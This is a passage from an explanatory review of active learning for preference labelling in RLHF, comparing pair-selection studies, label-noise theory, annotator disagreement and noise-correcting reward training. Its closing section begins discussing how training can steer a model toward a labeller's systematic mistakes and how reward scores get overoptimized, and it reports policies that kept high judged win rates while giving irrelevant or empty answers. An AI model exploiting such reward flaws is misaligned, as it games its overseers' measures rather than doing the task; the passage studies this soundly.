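For ActiveUltraFeedback, Melikidze and colleagues collected responses to each prompt from 30 language models, which gives 435 possible pairs. Most of their methods picked one pair per prompt for labelling. A large language model labelled the pairs by scoring each response for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The response with the higher average score was the preferred one.

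They trained a new reward model on the resulting pairs and tested it on the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Separately, they trained a policy on the same pairs with DPO and tested it on four other benchmarks. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, in points out of 100. They estimate that differences below 0.8 points for the policy and 2 points for the reward model could be due to chance.

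| Method | Responses judged per prompt | Policy | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 1.6 | 23.0 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | **33.9** |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 3.6 | 28.7 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | **13.7** | 10.0 |

For each response, MaxMinLCB finds the rival that the response has the lowest worst-case chance of beating. It then picks the response for which that chance is highest and pairs it with that rival. UltraFeedback takes four random responses and pairs the best with one of the other three. MaxMin pairs the best of all 30 responses with the worst.

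InfoMax, which selects the most uncertain pair, produced a reward model 1.9 points better than random pairs did, just under the threshold, but a policy 3 points worse. Double Thompson sampling, which Dwaracherla and colleagues recommended in 2024, did worse than random pairs on both measures. It was good at finding strong responses but often paired two of them, and DPO learns little from a pair without a clear contrast.

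DRTS and DeltaUCB aim to select pairs with a large gap in quality, and they beat random pairs on both measures. Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs did better than policies trained on 60,000 random pairs, which is the basis for the claim of one-sixth. Reward models needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full set without active selection. Active selection therefore saved about a third of the labels for reward models and at least five-sixths for policies.

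It's also doubtful that more informative labels explain the policy's improvement. DeltaQwen, which pairs a large model's response with a small one's and uses no labels, produced the best policy. DPO seems to benefit mainly from the contrast between the two responses, which a project can sometimes get without labeling. Reward models need more variety, and the one trained on DeltaQwen's pairs was far worse than the one trained on random pairs.

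More than half of DRTS's advantage over random pairs came from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. DRTS led by 18.2 points there, compared with 3.1 on school mathematics and 2.2 on following instructions. Random pairs also did much better with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, though only with large datasets. For reward models, the original pairs in Skywork, a dataset curated for this purpose, still beat the pairs that DRTS and DeltaUCB chose for the same prompts.

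These savings are in labels only. Generating 30 responses to each of 10,000 prompts produces 300,000 responses, which Melikidze and colleagues acknowledge takes a lot of computing. Generating that many to save labels makes sense if experts do the labelling, but much less sense if a language model does.

### How much of the tenfold gain comes from selection?

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind report a bigger gain. Their policy, a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, did as well with fewer than 20,000 labels as standard training did with 200,000. They put the gains from earlier work on active exploration at two- to fivefold.

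The labels came from a simulator, a reward model based on the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It scored both responses and drew the winner at random, using the Bradley–Terry probability based on those scores. The measure of success was the win rate, the same simulator's average probability of preferring the new policy's response to the original policy's.

Asghari and colleagues compared four procedures:

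- **Offline training** collects every label on responses from the original policy, then trains the reward model, then the policy.
- **Periodic training** starts again after every 25,600 labels, using all the labels so far and collecting new ones on the latest policy's responses.
- **Online training** updates the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels. It generates 16 responses to each prompt and requests a label for a random pair.
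- **Information-directed exploration** is online training that requests a label for the pair on which 100 reward heads disagree most.

Comparing information-directed exploration with online training comes close to isolating the effect of selection. But the tenfold figure comes from a comparison with offline training, so it also includes the benefit of labelling up-to-date responses, which made a large difference in the 2017 experiments.

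Other differences contribute to the tenfold gain. For every 64 labels, the online procedures train the policy on 512 ordered pairs of responses, most of which pair a high-scoring response with a low-scoring one. Offline training uses 128 ordered pairs, all from random pairs. The online procedures also add a small positive constant to the training signal, which stops the policy from collapsing partway through training.

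Asghari and colleagues conclude that online training and selection each bring enormous gains. They plot online training separately but give a number only for the combination, a measured tenfold gain. Selection must account for only part of that gain.

The same paper's thousandfold gain is a projection. Asghari and colleagues had 200,000 training prompts, with one label for each. They fitted the following curve to the results of information-directed exploration and of offline training:

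win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels, and a and b are different for each procedure. Extending both curves suggests that a million labels with exploration would match a billion offline.

This projection is very sensitive to b. The number of offline labels needed to match the win rate from n labels with exploration grows in proportion to nʳ, where r is exploration's b divided by offline training's b. In the projection, n grows 50-fold, from 20,000 to a million, while the matching number of offline labels grows 5,000-fold, from 200,000 to a billion, so r has to be about 2.2. If r were 2, the gain at a million labels would be 500-fold, and if it were 2.4, about 2,400-fold. The projection also depends on the offline curve keeping its shape for 5,000 times as many labels as the experiments used.

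### No consistent gain in online DPO

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests selection more directly by comparing selected pairs with random ones under the same online procedure. Here too, the labelled responses come from the current policy. The experiments used DPO to train four language models with up to seven billion parameters, on prompts about harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. The labellers were three reward models (DeBERTa, Skywork and Beaver) and three versions of GPT-5. Each result is an average of three runs.

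The selection rule first keeps the prompts with the highest entropy. Then, unlike the version *CoAct* describes, it picks the pairs with the largest gap between the rewards implied by the policy's probabilities. The paper calls this uncertainty-based selection, but the second step favours pairs the policy is already confident about. The results below are therefore evidence against this rule, not against selection in general.

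The table counts how often each approach had the higher average win rate over the starting policy:

| Prompts | Labellers | Random ahead | Selection ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | DeBERTa, Skywork, Beaver, GPT-5-mini | 6 | 6 |
| Helpfulness | DeBERTa, Skywork | 5 | 1 |
| General instructions | DeBERTa, Skywork, three versions of GPT-5 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | | **17** | **10** |

Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The six results with GPT-5 labellers are more consistent, with random sampling ahead in all of them. With the full version of GPT-5, random pairs produced a policy that won 54.7% of comparisons with its starting point. Selected pairs produced one that won 49.0%, which is no improvement.

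A round of selecting, labelling and training also took 181 seconds, about 20 times as long as the 9 seconds for random sampling. This is a serious drawback if a model supplies the labels, because buying labels for more randomly chosen comparisons would probably be cheaper.

The extra computing needed to choose comparisons matters much less if people label them. Gleave and Irving assume that a careful comparison of two summaries takes five minutes, so three extra minutes of computing would be worthwhile if they saved even one label. But human comparisons aren't always expensive. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 comparisons of short clips cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for the same experiment cost about $25. Halving the number of labels would have saved only $18.

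*Random Is Hard to Beat* reports stability as the main benefit of selection. With Gemma-2B on the harmlessness prompts, random sampling lowered average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks by 9.6 points with Beaver as the labeller and by 12.4 points with DeBERTa, while selection barely changed it. The worst policies in the study kept high win rates even though they gave answers unrelated to the question or no answer at all.

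But this evidence is weak. The 9.6-point loss has a standard deviation of 15.9 points across three runs, roughly what you would get if one run lost nearly 30 points and the other two hardly changed. The opposite happened with Llama-3.2-3B on general instructions when DeBERTa was the labeller: accuracy fell by 9.4 points with selection and rose by 1.1 points with random sampling.

Average accuracy fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 comparisons with random sampling and in three with selection. If each of those averages reflects a single bad run, random sampling collapsed in six of 81 runs and selection in three of 81, a difference that chance could easily produce.

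### Later results from 2026

Two later papers tested new methods instead of repeating these experiments. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) adds a bonus to online DPO for responses that differ from those in earlier comparisons. The bonus mostly affects what the policy writes, not which of its responses go to the labeller.

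The experiment used an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained in three rounds, with a reward model supplying the labels and measuring the win rate. With plain online DPO, the win rate rose about ten points, from 62.4% after the first round to 72.5% after the third. Adding the bonus raised the final figure by another 1.6 points, to 74.1%. On AlpacaEval 2, which uses a different judge, the bonus added 5.4 points.

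Another test used programming problems, where the program that passed more test cases won the comparison. The policy solved 18.8% of medium-difficulty problems with the exploration bonus and 14.5% without it. This suggests that exploration can help when the labels are reliable, though preferences between chatbot answers have no such objective check.

*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) covers projects that must send all their comparisons to annotators in one batch. Its method generates many responses to each prompt and sets how often to label each possible pair before any labels exist. The method is designed to reduce the errors that would most harm the final policy, whereas D-optimal design is meant to estimate all of the reward model's weights accurately. In DPO experiments on film reviews and on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers,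 the method consistently needed fewer labels than common selection rules. Selection can therefore help without online training, at least when pairs are chosen directly to improve the policy.

### Why the studies disagree

The five main studies differ in almost every part of their design:

| Study | Pairs to choose from | Policy trains during labelling | Labeller | Compared with | Measure of success |
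|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Clips of the current agent | Yes | The task's true score | Random pairs | The task's true score |
| Gleave and Irving | 16 existing comparisons per label | No | People | Random pairs | Agreement with human labels |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Responses from 30 models | No | A language model | Random pairs and standard datasets | Benchmarks for policies and reward models |
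| Asghari and colleagues | 16 responses from the current policy | Yes | A larger reward model | Offline training, and online training with random pairs | Win rate according to the labeller |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Responses from the current policy | Yes | Reward models and GPT-5 | Random pairs | Win rate according to the labeller, and benchmarks |

Online training explains much of the difference between the headline figures, because a method looks far better against offline training than against online training with random pairs. But it can't explain the disagreement by itself, because *Random Is Hard to Beat* trained online and found no consistent gain, while Melikidze and colleagues labelled responses from a fixed set of models and found a large one.

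A more promising explanation is that only some selection rules can change the mix of prompts. Melikidze and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues label one pair for every prompt, so their rules affect only which responses the labeller compares. Gleave and Irving's rules chose among comparisons that were mostly about different posts, and the rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* discards whole prompts. Choosing prompts by uncertainty can fill the training data with one kind of difficult prompt, much as uncertainty selection fills a batch with near-duplicates, while random sampling keeps the original mix. An experiment could test this explanation by applying the same rule within prompts and across them.

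The range of responses probably matters too. Thirty models of very different sizes produce both excellent and terrible responses, so a rule that selects large gaps has more to choose from than it would with the more similar responses of a single policy. The rule in *Random Is Hard to Beat* also measured gaps by the policy's own implied rewards, whereas Melikidze and colleagues used a reward model that was updated on each new batch of labels. If the policy's implied rewards don't match the labeller's preferences, the largest gaps may be misleading.

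But large gaps aren't always better. Zhang, Tang and colleagues tried pairing responses from the previous round's policy with responses from the original model, which should often give an easy comparison. After three rounds, this gave a clearly lower average reward than pairing two responses from the current policy.

Separating the results for reward models from those for policies resolves some of the conflict. In DPO, the labelled pairs also train the policy, and an informative pair can be poor training data. InfoMax fits this pattern, since it produced a slightly better reward model than random pairs did but a worse policy. Asghari and colleagues avoid the problem by training the policy mostly on other pairs. When they tried updating the policy without a reward model, the results were not competitive.

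The results of Asghari and colleagues also weaken one of Gleave and Irving's explanations. Their 100 reward heads share a single language model, so they are even more alike than separately fine-tuned models, yet selection still seems to have helped. Small random networks that are never trained may keep the heads different enough. Alternatively, the heads may be better at finding an informative pair among 16 responses to the same prompt than among unrelated comparisons.

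The labeller is the most important difference for anyone who plans to pay people to label comparisons. Christiano and colleagues used a true score that was never wrong. Asghari and colleagues used a simulator that made only the kind of random errors that the reward model assumes. Melikidze and colleagues used a language model that scored responses one at a time, so its choices for a prompt could never form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. People can make mistakes, their mistakes may not be the kind that the reward model assumes, and their choices can form cycles.

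Of the five experiments, only Gleave and Irving's compared selected pairs with random ones using human labels. It used a small model and a fixed set of summaries, so it can't settle the question for current systems. A better test would repeat Asghari and colleagues' online experiment with people instead of the simulator, and compare the pairs that cause the most disagreement with random pairs from the same 16 responses.

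## What happens when the labeller is often wrong?

Wrong labels usually make active learning less efficient but not useless, as long as the errors are random enough to average out. The benefit can disappear if errors cluster on the examples that the selection rule prefers, or if asking the labeller again produces the same wrong answer, and human preferences seem to have both problems.

### Four kinds of error

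Suppose someone sorts hotel reviews into positive and negative ones. They can go wrong in several ways:

| Kind of error | Example | Does asking again help? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Clicking the wrong button on one review in ten | Yes |
| Near the border between classes | Guessing about a review that praises the room but not the food | Yes, but slowly |
| Varying by example | Guessing about reviews in a dialect the labeller barely reads | Slowly, unless someone else knows the dialect |
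| Persistent | Reading "Lovely, another cold shower" as praise | Only if someone else gets the joke |

These kinds of error can overlap, since persistence describes whether an error repeats and the others describe where errors fall. Theory often assumes that errors don't repeat. For example, *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning* (2013) analyses "non-persistent" noise, where each request has a fresh chance of getting a right answer.

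In the guessing game from the discussion of committees, the learner looks for a secret number between 0 and 1. If the labeller sometimes misreads a question, the learner can ask again and take the majority answer. But if the number is 0.50 and the labeller believes it is 0.52, every answer will be consistent with 0.52, so the learner will quickly find the wrong number and have no way to detect the mistake from the labels.

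### How many extra labels does noise require?

Suppose 60% of the reviews of one hotel are positive, and the labeller flips 30% of labels at random. The expected share of positive labels is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54%. The lead over 50% has shrunk from ten points to four, while each label varies about as much as before. Detecting a lead that is 0.4 times as large takes 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as many labels. In general, with a flip rate of η,

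labels needed = labels needed without flips × 1/(1 − 2η)².

The factor is 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20%, 6.25 at 30% and 25 at 40%. These values hold if flips are independent and equally likely for every example, and if each correct label is only weak evidence.

Labelling errors do more harm when a correct label would have settled a question outright. In the guessing game, a correct answer about the midpoint gives one bit, but an answer with a 30% chance of being wrong gives only 0.12 bits. Narrowing the interval to 1/1,024 therefore takes at least 84 questions on average instead of ten. Choosing questions at random would take about 2,000 even without errors, so active learning keeps a large advantage.

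*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) found that this holds more widely under bounded noise, where the chance of a wrong label stays below some limit under 50% for every example. As the target error shrinks, active learning's gain over random sampling behaves much as it does without noise. If that gain is exponential with a perfect labeller, it can stay exponential under bounded noise.

The guarantee becomes much weaker if errors can fall anywhere at any rate. Let η now be the error rate of the best model available, and ε the extra error that the project will accept. Kääriäinen proved in 2006 that some datasets force any active learner to request about η²/ε² labels. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) strengthened this to

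active learning: at least about d × η²/ε² labels,

where d measures how flexible the models are. The corresponding bound for random labels is d × η/ε², so these bounds differ only by a factor of η.

If the best model is wrong 10% of the time and the project accepts one extra percentage point of error, the bounds, ignoring constants, are 100d labels for active learning and 1,000d for passive learning. If it accepts only a tenth of a point, they rise to 10,000d and 100,000d. Active learning's advantage stays tenfold and no longer grows as the target gets stricter. If the best model is wrong 30% of the time, the advantage is only about threefold.

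The proof uses a dataset where most examples are identical and have an obvious label, while labels for the rest are nearly random. An active learner gains its advantage by skipping the obvious examples. But it still needs many labels to find out which label is more likely for the others, however it chooses its queries.

For years, researchers could achieve this factor-of-η advantage only for some kinds of model. In 2025, Hanneke proved in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning* that it is achievable for every kind, at least in the term that dominates when ε is small. This improves the theory, but the gain is still a constant factor for a given η, and a project with 100 labels may be far from the range where that term dominates.

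A project can avoid the hardest cases by letting its classifier abstain. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes an exponential reduction in the labels such classifiers need, without any limit on the noise. If the penalty for abstaining is slightly lower than the expected penalty for a random guess, the learner no longer has to determine which label is more likely when the two are almost equally likely.

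### Why uncertainty selection seeks out noise

A pool might contain 500 ordinary photographs and 500 solid-colour images whose labels are coin flips. A well-calibrated model soon assigns a probability of 0.95 to the correct class of a typical photograph, but it can never do better than 0.5 on a solid-colour image. Margin selection then requests labels for the solid-colour images until none remain, and all 500 labels are useless.

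In *Understanding and Improving Neural Active Learning on Heteroskedastic Distributions*, Khosla, Chew and Ash (2022) mixed data sources with different amounts of label noise. Selection methods that favour difficult examples strongly preferred the noisier source, even when it consisted of images like these, and the results could be catastrophic. Ash had helped to invent BADGE, which tends to favour uncertain examples too.

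BALD should avoid examples with random labels, because models that all predict 50% don't disagree. But neural networks can memorise random labels, and networks that have memorised them differently will disagree about the next randomly labelled example, such as a solid-colour image. To address this, Khosla and colleagues propose a fine-tuning method and a score that filters out noisy examples by comparing models' outputs.

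Real noise is usually less extreme. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) simulated label errors that become more common near the border between classes but stay below 45% for every example. Suppose the average flip rate is 10% and the average difficulty is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper's formula then gives the easiest examples a flip rate of 2% and the hardest 41.5%. By the (1 − 2η)² rule, a label for one of the hardest examples carries about a twentieth of the evidence of a label with the average flip rate. Uncertainty selection has to gain enough from the position of these examples to make up for their weaker labels.

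Uy compared margin selection with random sampling on three datasets, with 100 runs each and budgets of up to 120 labels. With correct labels, margin selection improved accuracy, with both classes weighted equally, by an average of 1.1 to 1.8 points over a run. This average advantage stayed above zero on every dataset up to a flip rate of 30%.

On the breast cancer diagnosis dataset, border errors reduced the advantage by 0.8 to 1.3 points more than uniform errors did, at flip rates from 2.5% to 20%. The other two datasets, on forged banknotes and telescope recordings, showed no such pattern.

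Border errors could do extra harm because uncertainty selection collects more of them, or because a wrong label near the border misleads the model more. To separate these explanations, Uy raised the uniform flip rate until both kinds of noise produced the same average share of wrong labels at the end of a run. Border errors then did not clearly do more damage. On the telescope data they did less, by 1.4 points at a 10% flip rate and 1.9 points at 15%. If the main problem is the number of wrong labels, checking the labels of difficult examples may help more than switching to another selection rule.

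These results probably overstate how well uncertainty selection works. Every run started with 20 labels guaranteed to be correct, a sixth of the final budget. A project with an unreliable labeller may have no such labels. The simulated errors were also placed along the decision boundary of a different type of model, so the examples that margin selection picked weren't always the ones most likely to be mislabelled.

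### Can a vote among rules fix this?

A vote among selection rules helps only if noise doesn't mislead all of them. Margin, entropy and least confidence usually use the same model's probabilities, so a wrong label that distorts those probabilities affects all three. TypiClust and MaxHerding don't use label values, so wrong labels can't affect their choices. They would also waste few labels on the solid-colour images, since one labelled image covers many near-duplicates.

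The counting method then matters a great deal. Suppose three uncertainty rules rank a solid-colour image first out of 1,000, and a diversity rule ranks it last. Under Borda count, the image gets 3,001 points and beats every example that averages 750 or fewer. If the points are multiplied instead, it loses to an example with only 178 points from each rule. Multiplying is useful here because the diversity rule can nearly veto noise that the uncertainty rules rank highly, whereas a union of the rules' top choices would include it.

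Committees of models share wrong labels too. Every member of a deep ensemble trains on all the wrong labels. With bagging and 50 labels, each member has a 64% chance of training on any given mistake, and there is about a 74% chance that at least three members of a committee of five train on it. Bagging can still help if the members trained on the wrong label disagree with the others, because the committee may then request labels nearby, and correct labels there can outweigh the mistake.

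The final model trains on the labels the labeller supplies, however good the selection is. Voting among selection rules cannot correct a wrong label, so a project also has to decide when to ask for a second opinion.

### Label again or label something new?

If three labellers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, their majority vote is right 78.4% of the time (0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3). With five such labellers, it is right 83.7% of the time.

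The table compares this with two other cases in which each labeller is still right 70% of the time. In the middle case, 20% of examples mislead everyone, and the remaining errors are independent:

| Labellers | Independent errors | 20% of examples mislead everyone | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.6% | 70% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 78.7% | 70% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% | 80% | 70% |

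Even with independent errors, repeated labels may be a poor use of the budget. Suppose a project can buy 300 labels from people who are right 70% of the time. It could label 300 examples once, 100 examples three times or 60 examples five times. Multiplying the number of examples by (1 − 2η)², where η is the error rate after a majority vote, gives 48, 32 and 27. So labelling new examples is the better choice if they are plentiful and equally useful, and if the model can average out the errors.

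Part of the loss comes from keeping only the majority's answer. A unanimous vote of three is right 93% of the time, but a two-to-one vote is right 70% of the time, the same as a single label. A project should therefore keep the vote counts and give unanimous examples more weight in training.

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis found in *Get Another Label?* (2008) that repeated labelling can improve both the labels and the model, though not always. It is more worthwhile when labels are noisy or new examples are costly to obtain. Relabelling selected examples worked better than relabelling all of them equally. They favoured examples whose existing labels conflicted or whose correct label a model was uncertain about.

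Ordinary uncertainty selection can request labels for the same example forever if it is allowed to relabel. For instance, a review that is half praise and half complaint may keep a predicted probability near 0.5 however many labels it gets. Lin, Mausam and Weld described this problem in 2016 in *Re-Active Learning* and proposed choosing the label, new or repeated, that would change the model's predictions most. If an example already has nine votes to one, another vote can't change the majority, so their method selects a different example.

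Looking only one label ahead can also undervalue relabelling. An example with three votes to one needs several opposing votes before its majority changes, so the next vote seems useless even if the current label is wrong. Lin and colleagues therefore also considered how many more votes it would take to change the majority.

### Choosing the labeller

The same (1 − 2η)² rule gives a rough estimate of how much more an accurate labeller is worth. A labeller who is right 90% of the time scores 0.64 and one who is right 70% of the time scores 0.16, so the first is worth up to four times the price if both make independent errors. Donmez and Carbonell's proactive learning makes this kind of comparison for each example, since a labeller may be reliable on one topic and not on another.

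A small project will struggle to measure a labeller's accuracy well enough. For a labeller who is right 70% of the time, a test of fifty questions with known answers gives a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. Their true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 83%, and by the same rule the value of their labels would range from 0.02 to 0.44. Learning which labeller to trust therefore uses up labels, much as learning which selection rule to trust does.

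With preferences, the most consistent labeller isn't always the most useful. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues found in 2023, in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, that it is often more informative to ask a less rational one. Suppose the probability of choosing the better response is σ(β × gap), where σ is the Bradley–Terry function and a higher β means a more consistent labeller. The information that one choice gives about the size of the gap is β² × p(1 − p):

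| True reward gap | Labeller with β = 1 | Labeller with β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.25 | **2.06** |
| 2 | **0.105** | 0.022 |

When the gap is 2, the consistent labeller picks the better response 99.8% of the time, so we learn almost nothing from their choices about how much better it is. The other labeller picks it 88% of the time, and that rate depends on the size of the gap. But when the gap is small, the consistent labeller is far more useful.

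This works only if the labeller's randomness follows the Bradley–Terry model and β is known. A tired person who clicks at random on a fifth of the pairs also looks inconsistent, but the random clicks contain no information about the gap.

### How noisy are human preferences?

People who compare chatbot answers often disagree. Melo and colleagues report agreement rates of 60% to 75%. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, on data from labellers who agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

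Labellers' agreement rate gives their error rate if every pair has a right answer and labellers err independently at the same rate. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so 73% agreement means each is right about 84% of the time. The factor for extra labels simplifies to 1/(2 × agreement − 1), which is 2.2 at 73% agreement and 5 at 60%. If labellers share a bias, they will agree more often and the estimate will be too optimistic.

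Some published estimates are much more alarming. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, used a program called Cleanlab to look for suspicious labels in five datasets:

| Dataset | Labelled by | Flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 6.1% |
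| HH-RLHF | People | **39.0%** |
| SHP | People | **47.8%** |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, and SHP comes from votes on Reddit. Cleanlab trains a classifier and flags labels that conflict with its predictions on examples it wasn't trained on. A flag can mean that the label is wrong, that the classifier is wrong, or that reasonable people disagree, so the 39% of comparisons flagged in HH-RLHF are not necessarily all mistakes.

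The percentage also probably counts individual responses rather than comparisons. Pan and colleagues report 125,334 flags among 321,600 samples, exactly twice the 160,800 pairs in the public training set, and they define their task as scoring one response at a time. Each pair therefore seems to have been split into one response labelled "good" and one labelled "bad". If both answers to a difficult question are poor and the annotator correctly picks the better one, the classifier may still flag that answer because it was labelled good.

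This could explain the pattern in the table. HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses people preferred, while the other three datasets have ratings for each response. Splitting comparisons into single responses would create conflicts even if every comparison were right.

The flags can also miss errors. If nearly all annotators prefer longer answers, the classifier will learn that preference, and it may flag the few annotators who correctly chose a shorter answer. Careful experts could provide a better estimate by rejudging random samples of flagged and unflagged comparisons. The flags would still be useful for deciding which comparisons to check first.

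### Selection with imperfect preferences

Researchers often replace people with simulated labellers, which are cheap and make errors of a known kind. In 2021, Lee, Smith and colleagues released *B-Pref*, a benchmark whose simulated labellers compare short clips of a robot's behaviour using the task's true reward, but with various flaws. One chooses between clips with probabilities set by the Bradley–Terry model, another flips a fixed share of its answers, and others skip pairs or call close ones equal.

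Another teacher is short-sighted and gives more weight to the end of a clip. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it, the first step of a 50-step clip counts only 0.6% as much as the last. More labels would average out random flips, but they would only make a reward model fit the short-sighted teacher's ranking more closely. In the benchmark's experiments, flipped answers clearly hurt the algorithms, which did well with a perfect teacher.

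Real human labels may be harder still. Zhou and Biyik compared five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including their own Kalman filter method, on 12 simulated control tasks. With each method, they chose 60 comparisons either at random or by information gain (the same quantity as BALD). With simulated labels, about 5% to 15% of which were wrong, choosing by information gain significantly improved three of the five methods, with the largest gain for a deep ensemble. The Kalman filter method improved only slightly, which could be due to chance, and dropout did slightly worse.

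They then repeated the comparison with preferences collected from crowd workers. None of the five methods did better with selected comparisons than with random ones, and none predicted the preferences well. Zhou and Biyik think this is likely because different workers wanted different things, while their own method assumes a single set of preferences.

The experiment can't confirm that explanation. The crowd labels may simply have contained more errors than the simulated ones, and 60 labels may have been too few to learn much from. Gleave and Irving, who also found no benefit from selection with human labels, suspected that randomness in the labels had masked the uncertainty that more data could reduce. In both studies even random sampling produced a poor reward model, so they provide little evidence about how selection performs once the model has learned the basics. Still, a method that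 works with simulated labels needs testing on human ones.

### Training with a few clean labels

A project can also correct for errors during training. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, use a small set of trusted labels to estimate how often the others are wrong. Their method, also called CleanRM, estimates two error rates for each response: μ, the chance that the labeller marks a good response as bad, and ν, the chance that they mark a bad one as good. If the recorded label r is 1 for good and 0 for bad, the corrected label is

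(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν).

If both error rates are 30%, the correction changes a recorded 1 to 1.75 and a recorded 0 to −0.75. A response whose true label is 1 then gets 1.75 with probability 0.7 and −0.75 with probability 0.3, which averages to exactly 1. Training applies the same correction to the penalty for each prediction, so the errors cancel on average.

The correction removes the bias but makes the labels more variable. The two corrected values are 2.5 times as far apart as 0 and 1, so their variance is 6.25 times as large. This is the same factor as before, so knowing the error rate doesn't remove the need for more labels.

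CleanRM estimates the error rates by matching noisy examples to trusted ones with similar text. It then adjusts the rates until the corrected labels agree as closely as possible with the labels of the matched trusted examples. The trusted examples need to resemble the rest of the data, so a random sample is probably better than a batch chosen by uncertainty.

Pan and colleagues tested this by keeping 5% of the training labels clean and adding simulated errors to the rest. The table shows R² on clean test data. An R² of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. SelectiveRM, the method from the paper that measured the flags, uses no trusted labels and ignores examples whose labels conflict with those of similar responses.

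| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one error rate for all examples | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| CleanRM | **0.343** | **0.483** | **0.803** |

CleanRM did best on all three datasets, and estimating a separate error rate for each example mattered a lot. Without any trusted labels, SelectiveRM still achieved 75% to 89% of CleanRM's improvement over ordinary training.

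The better reward models also produced safer policies. When Pan and colleagues used reward models to train Qwen3-8B, a small language model, its safety score on a set of harmful requests was 0.665 with ordinary reward training and 0.794 with CleanRM.

"A few" clean labels can still be a lot for a small project. HelpSteer has about 28,000 rated responses, so 5% is up to 1,400 trusted labels. The experiments also used ratings of single responses, and Pan and colleagues leave comparisons between responses to future work.

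Both papers tested their methods on the three datasets with few flags, using simulated errors. Neither used the original labels of HH-RLHF or SHP, where noise seemed worst. This matters particularly for SelectiveRM, which uses Cleanlab's estimate to set the share of data it ignores. On HH-RLHF it would ignore about 39% of the responses, many of which may have good labels.

### Error or disagreement?

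All these corrections assume that each example has a true label. Preferences may not have one, because people can want different things from a chatbot. Majority preferences can then form a cycle, as the votes of selection rules can. If three annotators rank three answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, even though nobody has made a mistake. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use the same pattern to show why no single reward function can fit such preferences. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a two-thirds majority corresponds to a reward gap of 0.69. A would have to be 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A, which is impossible. The best compromise gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair.

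With more labels, we could estimate the two-thirds majorities more precisely, but they would still be incompatible with each other. Uncertainty selection could also keep requesting labels for these pairs, because their predicted probabilities stay at 50%.

Giving the reward model richer features doesn't necessarily help. Dong and colleagues prove that richer features reduce one kind of error, because the model can distinguish more responses, but can increase another by exposing more preference cycles, which no reward can fit. In their experiments, which included real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, a medium number of features often worked best.

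Showing some pairs to the same people twice can help a project learn why its annotators disagree. Suppose people repeat their own choice 90% of the time but agree with one another only 70% of the time. If everyone had the same opinion and made only random slips, both figures would be about 90%. The gap means people differ in some stable way, so the project should record who made each choice and consider modelling groups of annotators separately. Correcting the minority's answers as if they were noise would remove real preferences from the data.

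However, a stable difference can still be an error. A labeller who always believes confident false answers will be as consistent as one with unusual taste. A project can check answers to factual questions against reliable sources, but it has no comparable check for questions of taste.

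## Can the selected examples be exploited, and what protects against it?

The selected examples can be exploited. If a labeller makes systematic mistakes, training can steer a model towards those mistakes, and a selection rule can make this worse by sending the labeller more of the examples they get wrong. Combining several reward models protects against mistakes that only some of them make. Protecting against mistakes they all share requires evidence from outside the system, such as random checks by a more careful labeller.

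### Why exploitation differs from noise

Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that

expected quality = average quality + (score − average score) × V/(V + N),

where V is the variance of true quality and N the variance of the noise. If the two are equal, an answer that scores 4 points above average is only 2 points better than average, in expectation. The score exaggerates, but a higher score still means higher expected quality. Choosing answers by such a score wastes some effort on noise without ever making the answers worse.

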